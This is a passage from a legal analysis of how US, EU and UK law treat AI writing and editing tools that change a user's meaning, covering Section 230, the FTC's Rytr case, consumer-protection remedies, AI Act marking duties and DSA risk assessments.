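Securities law will not protect a vendor if the roofer sues it, but the roofer would still have to prove every element of defamation, including fault. The roommate site also won in the end, because the Ninth Circuit held in 2012 that the housing laws did not apply to people choosing whom to share their homes with. The questions for which the site had lost its protection were therefore lawful.

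### No automatic early appeal

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided that Section 230 does not give companies a right to avoid a trial, although lawyers often describe it as an immunity. The case combined thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in young people. A trial judge had held that Section 230 barred some of the claims but not others, and Meta appealed before the trial.

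Federal courts normally allow an appeal only after a final judgment. One exception covers rulings that settle an important question separate from the merits and that an appeals court could not usefully review later. A ruling that denies a true immunity from suit can meet this standard, because a party loses its right not to face trial once the trial takes place.

In the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), Judge Nguyen held that Section 230 provides only a defence to liability, not immunity from suit. Meta relied on a clause providing that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state laws. Nguyen read the clause as overriding those laws, and pointed to other statutes in which Congress had explicitly granted immunity from suit. She acknowledged that the Ninth Circuit had sometimes described Section 230 as immunity from suit, but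 it had never had to decide the question. The Tenth Circuit, the only other appeals court to decide it, reached the same conclusion in 2016.

A judge can still dismiss a case early under Section 230, as Seeborg did in *Suddeth*. But if the judge refuses, a vendor in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, must usually go through the exchange of evidence, and possibly a trial, before it can appeal. It can ask for permission to appeal sooner, but the trial judge in the Meta litigation refused one such request.

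Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that the ruling will make lawsuits longer and more expensive for services of every size. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) accuses the court of dismissing its own earlier language. Both have some support from Kozinski, who wrote in 2008 that the statute should spare websites "costly and protracted legal battles" as well as liability. The privacy group EPIC gives the opposing argument, that a company could prolong a case indefinitely by appealing each ruling separately.

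The expense for a writing tool is likely to come from proving which words the software changed. On the same day as the Ninth Circuit's decision, the judge in *Forrest* penalised Meta for failing to keep data on how its tools altered advertisements. He held that any reasonable social media company would know that such data was "central" to Section 230. The court will generally assume, where records are missing, that Meta's software used every alteration it prepared for an advertisement. Meta must also pay Forrest's legal fees for the dispute.

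A vendor that keeps both the source text and the output could show that the customer, not the tool, accused the roofer. But it would also be storing private drafts, including many that users never meant to send. The rules for telephone relay, by contrast, generally forbid operators to keep a record of the conversation.

### An indirect fidelity rule

Section 230 gives vendors a reason to preserve their users' meaning. A vendor whose tool makes only small corrections stays protected even when users lie, but it loses that protection if the tool adds accusations of its own. To stay protected, a vendor could compare the tool's output with the source text, which would also help it defend against a negligence claim.

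The incentive may also discourage useful editing. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's advice to platforms, recommends avoiding rewrites that steer what users say, keeping hosting posts separate from generating text, and labelling AI-generated text. A platform that followed this advice might withdraw a tool that helps people with poor English write a clear complaint. Yet the test does not require that much caution, since an edit can change every word of a review without adding anything unlawful. The Ninth Circuit saw no undue burden in asking companies not to break the law themselves.

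A vendor can't be sure which edits a court will consider harmless, and it may now have to wait until after a trial to appeal. Large companies can afford that better than small ones. Tushnet identifies a related problem in *Bouck*, where Seeborg suggested that Meta might have known about the fraud because its automated review had approved the advertisements. If courts treat a vendor that runs a check as knowing what the check missed, the vendor may prefer not to check for added accusations at all. Congress passed Section 230 after the Prodigy case to remove the same kind of incentive.

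A broad exception for AI could remove the incentive Section 230 gives vendors to keep their tools faithful to the user's text. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would have withdrawn Section 230 protection from claims involving generative AI, but it did not become law. Under such a rule, a vendor whose AI only corrected a user's spelling could have no more protection than one whose AI invented an accusation.

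The incentive mainly benefits people like the roofer. It does little for the customer whom version B misrepresents, because praising a roofer is not unlawful. Section 230 would probably not stop that customer from suing the vendor, since the complaint would be about the tool's own change. The Ninth Circuit has also let some contract claims proceed because they enforce a company's promise and do not treat the company as the publisher of someone else's words. The customer would have more difficulty finding a promise or duty that the vendor broke.

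A state could create a duty of fidelity for these tools, but Section 230 overrides state laws that conflict with it. In the Ninth Circuit, Section 230 bars a claim if the underlying duty would require a company to monitor what other people post. It would therefore probably block a law requiring vendors to check whether customers' complaints were true. A law against changing "not" to "now" would have a much better chance, because it would hold vendors responsible only for what their own tools did.

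## Does consumer protection law require a writing tool to keep the user's meaning?

Consumer protection law requires a writing tool to keep the user's meaning if the vendor told customers that it would. The duty goes little further in the United States, because the main federal statute prohibits misleading people about a product and rarely sets a standard for the product itself. EU and UK law also require a paid tool to perform as users can reasonably expect, so a proofreading tool probably has to keep the word "not" where the user wrote it. The customer in version B is unlikely to recover much money in any of these places.

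### When an advertising claim is deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it, so customers cannot sue under it. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, listed the three elements of deception in his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). There must be a representation, omission or practice, it must be likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, and it must be material, which here means likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC does not have to show that the company actually fooled anyone, and the company's motive is irrelevant.

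The FTC presumes that an express claim is material. Sayyed (2026), a former FTC official, explains in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that if an implied claim is not reasonably clear from the advertisement itself, the FTC needs outside evidence of how consumers understood it, such as a survey. Sayyed also notes that the rules allow puffery, meaning boasts that nobody takes literally.

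A company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before advertising it. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the software was trained mainly on academic writing and was only 53% accurate on general text.

### A promise to keep the user's meaning

Suppose a vendor advertises that its button "fixes your grammar without changing your meaning". This is an objective claim, because anyone can compare the source text with the output. The claim is also express and concerns the tool's main function, so the FTC would presume it is material.

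Version B alone would not prove the advertisement false, since reasonable users know that software makes occasional mistakes. To decide whether the claim is deceptive, the FTC would look at the vendor's tests rather than apply a fixed error rate. Published studies have found changes of meaning often enough that a vendor could hardly argue that testing was unnecessary. After *Workado*, a test on student essays would also be weak support for a claim about a tool that people use on reviews, complaints and job applications. The test would also have to detect a changed "not", which a general measure of similarity might miss.

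A promise that a tool "keeps your voice" is harder to enforce because some customers will take it to mean their tone and others their opinions, and the FTC might need a survey to show which. Even without advertising, a vendor that labels a button "Proofread" may be implying that the tool will preserve the user's meaning, more so than one that labels it "Rewrite." The word "Proofread" is probably clear enough that the FTC would not need a survey to prove the implied claim.

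A vendor can act unfairly under the FTC Act without misleading anyone. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury, though embarrassment usually does not count. The vendor of an editing tool would reply that users can avoid the harm by reading the output, which is reasonable for version C but weaker for a translation into a language the user cannot read.

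### What the small print can undo

AI companies tend to be much more cautious in their terms of service than in their marketing. Sayyed recounts that the FTC collected the second and third slogans below, among others, in 2026.

| Product | Marketing | Terms of service |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn's proofreading feature | Meant to preserve the user's voice | AI content "might be inaccurate, incomplete, delayed, misleading or not suitable for your purposes" |
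| Anthropic's Claude | "Meet your thinking partner" | Users should not rely on outputs "without independently confirming their accuracy" |
| xAI's Grok | "truth-seeking AI companion" | Output may contain hallucinations |

Sayyed regards slogans like the last two as puffery, and is surely right about "thinking partner." LinkedIn's description is more specific, although a claim about voice is still vaguer than one about meaning.

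A disclaimer can prevent deception if it changes what a reasonable customer expects. A note beside the button that reads "This tool can change your meaning, so check names, numbers and negatives" might do so, though it would weaken the advertisement. A sentence deep in the terms of service does not, because fine print cannot correct a prominent misleading impression. The warnings in the table are also weak because they mostly concern whether output is accurate. A customer could fairly read them as warnings about a chatbot's factual errors, rather than about a proofreader's changes to the customer's own sentence.

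Even a prominent warning may not protect users in practice, since warnings made no reliable difference in the experiments by Röttger and colleagues.

The terms can still defeat the user's own claim. OpenAI's US terms, for example, send most disputes to arbitration and cap the company's liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months. American courts often enforce such clauses. They may therefore protect a vendor from a customer's claim, as the terms on the back of the telegraph form protected the telegraph company from Frank Primrose's, even though they would not help the vendor against the FTC.

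### Rytr and the invented roofing reviews

The FTC brought its only major case against a writing assistant, Rytr, in September 2024. The small company, which had earned $3.8 million in a year, offered 43 templates for text such as emails, articles and advertisements, including one called "Testimonial & Review". The user picked a language, tone and level of creativity, typed some keywords or a title, and received up to three finished reviews.

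According to the FTC's *Complaint*, these reviews contained "specific, often material details that have no relation to the user's input". In one session, the user entered only "this roofing contractor" and "roof damage repair", and the tool praised the contractor's fair price, timely installation, help with insurance paperwork and meticulous survey of the property. In another, the user entered "this roofing company near me" and "called them for roof inspection", and the review began "I am a roofer by trade". These examples go further than version C, which distorts a real experience, because the tool had almost no source text and made up the whole experience.

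The FTC charged Rytr with supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of deception and with unfairness. Under the first theory, a company that gives others the means to deceive the public violates Section 5 itself. The theory goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a manufacturer that falsely labelled its clothing as wool. The retailers knew the truth but the shoppers did not, and the Court held the manufacturer responsible. On unfairness, the FTC argued that shoppers would waste money because of fake reviews they could not recognise, and that honest businesses would lose sales.

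The FTC's best evidence came from Rytr's own records, which showed that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One had produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services, and another over 39,200 in a single month for "replica" designer handbags and watches. The FTC concluded that the review template had little or no legitimate use. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said of its AI cases that "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books", as quoted in PYMNTS's *FTC to Settle Complaint Against Rytr for Enabling AI-Generated Reviews*.

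Two of the five commissioners dissented. One of them, Ferguson, objected that almost any tool can help someone deceive, including pencils, printers and word processors. The older cases involved products that were deceptive in themselves or had no lawful purpose, such as punch boards made for illegal lotteries. He argued that the supplier of a product that also has honest uses should be liable only if it knew or had reason to know that a customer would use the product to break the law.

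The other dissent, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), argues that the majority mistook drafts for finished reviews. A dog owner who reads an AI draft claiming that a shampoo reduced shedding might remember that the shedding got worse, and so write a more useful review. Holyoak also denied that the drafts were Rytr's own statements, since users chose the tone and decided whether to post anything.

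Both dissenters pointed out that the FTC had not identified any Rytr review that someone had posted. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* calls this unusual, because the FTC normally pairs a means-and-instrumentalities charge with an allegation that somebody deceived consumers. The sample reviews came from the FTC's own investigators.

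Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Nelson Mullins' *Rytr or Wrong*. The FTC approved the final order 3–2 in December 2024. The order banned Rytr from selling any service dedicated to, or promoted for, generating reviews, and the ban was to last 20 years.

The majority was responding to a real problem, since it is hard to imagine an honest reason for one person to need 39,200 reviews of replica goods. But those figures concerned particular subscribers, and the FTC could have built a narrower case on what Rytr knew about them. The ban also took the template away from people who wanted help with one truthful review. However, Holyoak's careful dog owner may not be typical, since writers in the main study by Röttger and colleagues usually left the AI's paragraph unchanged.

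### What is left of the theory

On 22 December 2025 the FTC voted 2–0 to set the order aside. Holyoak and the three commissioners of the old majority had left, and Ferguson was now chairman. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump had told the agency to review its past orders and remove those that unduly burdened AI innovation. This was the first time the FTC had acted on that instruction, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

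The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* adopts most of the dissenters' reasoning. It identifies at least three situations in which the means-and-instrumentalities theory can apply:

- a supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers
- the product or service is inherently deceptive
- the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to violate Section 5.

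The FTC found that the complaint against Rytr fit none of them. Large numbers of reviews did not show that Rytr knew of any deception, or even that anyone had published the reviews. The unfairness charge failed because the complaint alleged no facts showing a likely injury and left out the tool's benefits. The FTC reasoned that an order that corrected no violation protected nobody and only burdened the industry.

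So the theory still applies, but rarely to a general writing tool. A vendor could still be liable if it kept serving a roofing firm after learning that the firm was posting fake praise about itself, but probably not if its tool unexpectedly produced version C for an honest customer. No court has tested either view of the case, and a future FTC could return to the earlier one.

Holyoak's point about authorship is also open to challenge. In *Bouck*, the Section 230 case about investment scams, Judge Seeborg treated text from Meta's advertising tool as Meta's own creation, although advertisers had prompted it. He was applying a different statute, but it would be odd to attribute a sentence to the vendor under Section 230 and only to the user under consumer protection law.

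The *Rytr* charges were about protecting readers from false reviews, not users whose meaning a tool had changed. A user's better argument is that the vendor misdescribed the tool. When the FTC withdrew the *Rytr* order, it promised to keep pursuing companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI".

### The executive order on "truthful outputs"

Eleven days before the FTC withdrew the *Rytr* order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state regulation of AI. The executive order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. The main target was Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which required companies to guard against discriminatory results in areas such as hiring and lending.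 The White House feared that a company might make its model's answers less accurate to avoid liability.

The FTC released its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal for public comment on 1 July, almost four months after the deadline. Colorado had revised its law by then.

The FTC argues that AI companies have represented that their systems aim for "output that faithfully and accurately achieves users' stated objectives", a phrase quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026). A company that deliberately steers the output towards some other goal without clearly telling users is therefore likely to deceive them, and a state law requiring the steering is no defence. The FTC also argues that the federal statute overrides any state law that requires a company to deceive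 people.

The proposal is aimed at deliberate design choices, although the word "faithfully" makes it sound like a fidelity duty. The FTC does not regard errors caused by technical limits as deceptive in themselves, but a company could violate Section 5 by misrepresenting how often they occur. Version B looks like such an error. The proposal would apply, however, if a review site had secretly trained its editing tool to soften complaints about its advertisers. The shift towards approval that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured is a harder case, because it may be a side effect of training models to be agreeable, with nobody intending to change what users think about feminism or abortion.

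The public comments were mostly about state law and free speech. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) agreed that consumers rely on what AI companies say publicly, while EPIC (2026) rejected the idea that a company deceives anyone by obeying a state AI law. The strongest objection to the FTC's claim to override state law came from Sayyed, who argued that deception is a mismatch between what a company says and what its product does, so a company can obey a state law without deceiving users if it tells them about it. The argument is persuasive, and the FTC accepts that adequate disclosure changes what consumers expect.

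Critics also attacked the idea of accuracy. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) compares a language model to a search engine, which may return true or false statements but has no single correct output. Sayyed makes a similar objection about marriage advice or a draft of a persuasive essay. These objections are much weaker against a claim about editing, because the user's own sentence provides the standard. Sayyed would limit the FTC's theory to matters that people can verify, such as "whether a system followed a stated constraint". An instruction to correct only the grammar is such a constraint, so even Sayyed's narrower theory could cover the customer's complaint.

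At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's statement as a proposal with no effective date, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version since. A final statement would show companies what the FTC intends to enforce, but it would not bind the courts.

A state law requiring editing tools to preserve meaning is not an obvious target of the executive order, because it would stop vendors from altering text. It could, however, require a tool to keep a false statement. If the roofer really had fixed the leak, the tool would have to keep the customer's "not", although "now" would be true. But the customer asked only for better grammar, so the faithful output would still meet the FTC's test of serving the user's stated objective.

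### Reasonable expectations in the EU and UK

In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits false or deceptive claims about a product's main characteristics if they are likely to affect an average consumer's decision. It permits obvious exaggeration, much like the American rule on puffery. National courts and authorities can require a company to prove its factual claims, and can treat a claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or inadequate. Since 2022, EU countries have also had to give consumers individual remedies for misleading claims, including compensation.

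The Digital Content Directive of 2019 goes further by regulating the tool as well as the advertising. It covers online services that process a consumer's text, whether the consumer pays in money or, in most cases, provides personal data instead. The service must match the contract's description, be fit for the usual purposes of such services, and have the qualities consumers can reasonably expect, taking the vendor's public statements into account. A proofreading tool that regularly reverses the meaning of sentences would fail this test even if the vendor had never promised to preserve it. It is less clear that a single reversal would, since consumers may reasonably expect a rare mistake.

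The directive also makes disclaimers much harder to use. A vendor can fall below the normal standard only if it specifically told the consumer which characteristic was deficient, and the consumer expressly and separately accepted this when making the contract. A general warning that AI can make mistakes is unlikely to be specific enough, and ticking a box to accept all the terms is not separate acceptance. For a subscription, the vendor has to prove that the service met the standard throughout the subscription.

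In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires paid digital content to be of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described. How the act applies to a tool that runs entirely online is less certain, because a court might class the tool as a service. The vendor would then have to use reasonable care and skill, and what it said about the service would become part of the contract if the customer relied on it. Either way, the vendor cannot use its terms to exclude these duties. Unlike the EU directive, the act gives little protection to people who use a free tool.

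The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 now governs misleading advertising in the UK. It lets the Competition and Markets Authority fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. A large vendor has more reason to fear such a fine than any claim over a single review.

### What could the customer in version B recover?

Suppose the customer pays 12 dollars, euros or pounds a month for a tool advertised as correcting grammar without changing meaning. The customer withholds 400 of the roofer's bill because of the leak. The roofer sues and submits version B of the review as evidence. The judge believes it and awards the roofer the 400.

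| Law | Possible recovery from the vendor |
|---|---|
| FTC Act | Nothing, because only the FTC can enforce it |
| New York consumer statutes | $500, or more if the vendor acted knowingly |
| EU Digital Content Directive | A corrected service, then some of the €12 back or cancellation; national law decides whether to add the €400 |
| UK Consumer Rights Act | A repair or repeat performance, or up to £12 back, and possibly £400 in damages |
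| New EU Product Liability Directive | Nothing, because the loss is purely financial |

State consumer laws partly fill the gap left by the FTC Act. New York's false advertising statute lets an injured person recover their actual loss or $500, whichever is greater. The customer would still have to show that the misleading advertisement caused a loss, and might have to do so in arbitration.

In a European claim, a refund is easier to get than the 400, which requires proof that the customer lost the case because of version B and that the vendor could have foreseen this kind of loss. The vendor would also argue that the customer caused the loss by posting the review without reading it. German law is relatively favourable to the customer because it presumes that a party who broke a contract was at fault, but it also reduces damages if the claimant was careless. In most of these systems, courts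 would award little or nothing for the customer's embarrassment at having praised a bad repair. English law is a partial exception because its regulations on misleading practices allow some compensation for distress.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. This could help a patient who took the wrong dose because of a faulty translation. But the directive provides compensation only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. It does not cover damage to reputation or purely financial loss.

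The customer might argue that changing "not" to "now" corrupted their data. Even if a court accepted this, the customer could recover only the resulting material loss under the directive, and retyping one line costs nothing. The argument would be more useful to someone whose tool had overwritten the only copy of a long family history. It would not help a freelance translator with the same problem in a client's report, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes.

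## Where does EU AI law draw the line between correcting a text and changing it?

The EU's AI Act draws the line at edits that affect a text's meaning, style or intent. If a tool makes such an edit, the vendor must put a machine-readable mark on the output so that other people can find out that AI wrote or altered it. The vendor does not have to restore what the user meant. If version C carried the mark, it would comply with this part of the act even though it contains a false accusation.

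### What the vendor has to mark

Article 50(2) applies to the "provider" of an AI system that generates text, images, audio or video, which for a writing tool is normally the vendor. The provision covers both free and paid tools, and it covers vendors outside the EU if people use their output there. The vendor must mark the output so that software can identify it as artificially generated or manipulated, and must make available a means of detecting the mark.

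The duty has one exception for law enforcement and two for editing. In the text reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, the duty does not apply "to the extent" that AI systems "perform an assistive function for standard editing", or if they do not substantially alter the input or its meaning ("the semantics thereof").

Vendors can choose how to mark their output, such as with a watermark (a statistical pattern in the choice of words) or metadata (information stored with a file). In August, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic had set out how it would mark Claude's text.

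These techniques work better on long documents than on a one-line review. Copying the text into a review site usually removes the metadata, and a dozen words are too few to carry much of a statistical pattern. Even a mark that survives reveals little, because vendors do not have to record what their tools changed. A neighbour who checked version C might learn that AI was involved, but not that the customer never accused the roofer of taking the money.

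The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). That grace period has ended (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

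### Meaning, style or intent

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the exceptions. The Commission first published the text on 20 July in its *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026). The guidelines still needed formal adoption in all EU languages then, according to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). By early November, the Commission's website described them as adopted and offered translations. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

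Under the guidelines, standard editing means preparing existing content for publication, for example by making small improvements to grammar, readability or format, but not generating new content. An edit is no longer standard if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". The exception for tools that do not substantially alter input uses almost the same test, but it must be assessed case by case, also considering factors such as the format and type of content.

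The European Commission lists spelling and grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing, translation and transcription as exempt from marking. Vendors must mark summaries and paraphrases that change "style, structure and meaning" beyond minor corrections. If one tool does both kinds of work, the vendor can leave the lightly edited text unmarked. In a menu like Apple's, the proofreading command could therefore return unmarked text and the compose command marked text.

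The general test and the example of paraphrasing do not quite match. Suppose the customer asks for a more professional tone and receives "The roofer arrived two days behind schedule, and the leak has not been fully repaired." The style has changed but the meaning has not. A material change of style is enough to require a mark under the general test, but the example combines style, structure and meaning, so a vendor could reasonably argue that the text does or does not need a mark.

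If altering style alone counts as changing a text, the EU test is stricter than the American libel rule in *Masson* and closer to the court interpreter's duty. This makes some sense for a labelling rule, since a reader may want to know that software supplied the polished tone even if the facts are the customer's own.

| Output | Effect of the edit | Does the vendor have to mark it? |
|---|---|---|
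| Version A | Corrects grammar and punctuation | No |
| Version B | Reverses the claim about the leak | Yes on the Commission's test, though the vendor could dispute it |
| Version C | Replaces the complaint with an accusation | Yes |

### When a corrector gets it wrong

The vendor would defend version B by citing the wording of the act, which exempts a tool to the extent that its *function* is standard editing. A proofreading tool has that function even when it makes a mistake, just as a spellchecker is still a spellchecker when it suggests the wrong word. The Commission looks at the result instead, so an edit that reverses a claim is no longer standard editing, whatever the vendor calls the tool. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because otherwise a vendor could avoid marking heavily rewritten text by labelling the tool as proofreading.

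But the Commission's reading is hard to apply to rare mistakes. A vendor can't single out an output for marking because its tool changed "not" to "now" unless it knows about the change, and if it knew, it would reverse the change instead. It could mark everything the tool returns, but then a detector might flag a student's essay as AI-manipulated because the tool had moved two commas. Most vendors of proofreading tools will probably leave all their output unmarked, including output that contains these mistakes.

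Regulators can still distinguish between a tool that occasionally changes what people mean by mistake and one that does so regularly. When setting a fine, they should consider how serious the breach was and whether the vendor was negligent. A vendor whose own tests showed that the tool often reversed users' meaning would struggle to claim that it only performed standard editing.

Another problem is that the exception for minor alterations refers to input provided by the "deployer". In the act, a deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for more than purely personal purposes. Read literally, the exception would cover a company's text but not a customer's review. The Commission doesn't make this distinction in its examples, and a court would probably avoid it too, because the result would be absurd.

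### Is it sound to exempt translations?

The Commission lists "AI-generated translations of text" as exempt without clearly requiring them to be accurate. One reason for leniency is that a translated review starts from a person's own statement, so it is less deceptive than a review that software invented. Another is that if vendors had to mark every translated menu and web page, readers would learn less from the mark about where the ideas came from.

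However, the act exempts only systems that leave the meaning substantially intact, and translations sometimes change it. A translation that turns "not fixed" into "now fixed" changes the meaning as much as version B does, and non-binding guidelines cannot extend the exemption to cover such a translation. Eye-Able, a vendor whose products include a translation tool, claims the exemption for a "meaning-preserving translation". Limiting the exemption in this way is the better reading, although Eye-Able will often be unable to tell which translations qualify.

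The same problem affects transcription. The Commission exempts it on the ground that it does not alter the meaning, but a transcript can alter the meaning if the software mistranscribes a word such as "not".

A hidden mark would be a poor safeguard for translations. Readers benefit more from a visible notice and a link to the original. X provides both for the posts it translates, but Article 50(2) does not require either.

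### A duty to the audience

The marking duty exists so that people can distinguish AI-generated content from other content and check its origin. The European Commission says it benefits everyone likely to be exposed to the content, along with regulators, researchers, the media and online platforms. Users may be part of that audience, but the duty does not protect their interest in having a tool preserve their meaning. *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says that Article 50 requires transparency about AI and does not restrict it.

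The customer in version B could complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces EU product rules. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the act can complain. But the complaint would be about a missing mark, and winning it would not restore the word "not" or compensate the customer. Consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act, but they would face the same difficulty. A customer who wants money back has to rely on EU consumer law instead.

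Marking a text does not protect the vendor from other claims either. The roofer could sue over version C under national defamation law whether or not it was marked.

The exemption gives vendors a modest reason to be faithful to users' text. A tool that only corrects can promise its users that detectors won't flag their text as AI-generated, which students and job applicants may value. Section 230 gives American vendors a similar incentive, but the reward is protection from liability.

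### Does the AI Act cover biased editing?

Tsirtsis and colleagues examine the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, and argue that EU law has a "severe accountability gap". They conclude that the biases they measured in edited posts are problematic but legal. This conclusion is largely right about the AI Act but more doubtful about the DSA.

The paper describes the AI Act as not yet in force and mentions the marking duty only in a footnote, but the Act entered into force in August 2024, and Article 50 now applies. An edit that turns a cautious post into an enthusiastic one changes its meaning and style, so the vendor would normally have to mark it. Marking doesn't close the gap, because a marked post can be as biased as an unmarked one.

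Article 50(4) requires deployers to visibly label AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or the environment. Tsirtsis and colleagues think platforms will rarely have to meet this duty. The guidelines support this view, since a platform that only hosts other people's posts is not a deployer. A private person who posts about abortion or about a roofer is not a deployer either.

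Professionals are deployers, however, and the European Commission defines professional activity broadly enough to include freelance work. A self-employed tax adviser who uses an AI tool to rewrite a LinkedIn post about a new tax law may therefore have to label it. The adviser can avoid the label by taking editorial responsibility for the post and reviewing its substance, including its facts, rather than just glancing over the grammar.

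The exemption no longer applies if someone uses AI to make a substantive edit after the review. Ian Gottlieb, the Connecticut lawyer who checked his brief before ChatGPT reworked it, would not have qualified. A newspaper must label an AI translation of an article about a town council unless a person has reviewed the translation, even though the vendor does not have to mark it.

Article 50(4) covers more biased edits than Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest, but it makes the wrong person responsible for labelling them: the adviser whose opinion the tool distorted, rather than the vendor that built the tool. The label also tells readers only that AI was involved, not which way it shifted the argument.

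The AI Act imposes stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, including those intended to influence elections or how people vote. An "improve my post" button has no such purpose. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that the rule might apply if researchers proved that these tools influence voting. That seems unlikely, because the category depends on what a system is intended to do rather than on its effects. Article 5 does ban some manipulative techniques because of their effects, but only if they seriously distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm, which making a post about school uniforms slightly too enthusiastic would not do.

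Whether Article 55 covers biased editing is less clear. It requires companies behind the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Tsirtsis and colleagues think biased editing falls short of a systemic risk, which they describe in terms of illegal, false or discriminatory content and disinformation spreading at scale.

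Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk to include reasonably foreseeable harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, if it can spread at scale. A recital in the act's explanatory preamble also mentions "harmful bias" with risks to communities and societies. A tool that shifted millions of political posts in one direction could plausibly fit this description, even if every post was an opinion and none contained a false claim.

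The stronger objection is that a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most powerful models. Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar biases in models as small as Llama 3.1 8B, which is far below the computing threshold. This suggests the problem does not depend on exceptional capability. A platform could also run its editing tool on a small model to which Article 55 does not apply.

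### The risk duties of large platforms

Article 34 of the DSA is a better argument against the gap. It applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X and LinkedIn. They must assess systemic risks from the design or use of their services, including effects on freedom of expression, civic discourse and elections. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks.

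Tsirtsis and colleagues accept that biased editing could harm free expression and public debate, but say that more research must first establish a causal link. They also doubt that biased text counts as disinformation, which has to be false or misleading. They probably ask for too much on both points. Article 34 covers "actual or foreseeable" negative effects, so a platform cannot wait for proof of harm before assessing a risk. The European Commission refers to harm to elections and civic discourse "including through disinformation", which implies that harm can also arise in other ways.

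A platform must also assess the risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. Whether an editing button meets that standard would depend on how many people used it and what they used it on. The case that it does would be stronger if a study on a live platform confirmed the network effects that Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated.

Their audit of X provides more direct evidence about design. X's "Explain this post" feature uses Grok to add context to other people's posts. The researchers ran X's published instructions on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, and found that Grok's comments supported the pro-life posts more often. The bias was no longer statistically significant when they removed the instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives". The sample was small, and the feature explains posts rather than editing them. Even so, a platform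 that can change a bias by deleting one line of instructions would struggle to argue that the bias was unforeseeable or impossible to reduce.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also doubt that the EU will enforce the DSA against large American companies. Enforcement has been slow, but in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for other breaches of the act. No court appears to have decided whether biased editing is a systemic risk under Article 34.

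Even on the broader reading, these duties would give an individual user little protection. A platform could meet them by testing its tool and correcting a general bias, even if the tool still occasionally returned version B. Article 54 lets users seek compensation for loss caused by a breach of the DSA, but the customer would have to prove that a poor risk assessment led to one wrong word. The duties also do not apply to a company that sells a writing app but runs no large platform or search engine, however many people use the app.

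Data protection law, which Tsirtsis and colleagues do not discuss, may be more useful when the platform itself publishes the altered words. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to correct inaccurate personal data about them, and EU courts interpret "personal data" broadly. If X mistranslates a user's post, or Instagram attaches a false headline to it, the user could argue that the platform is attributing to them a statement they never made.

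## Could a law on fidelity amount to compelled speech?

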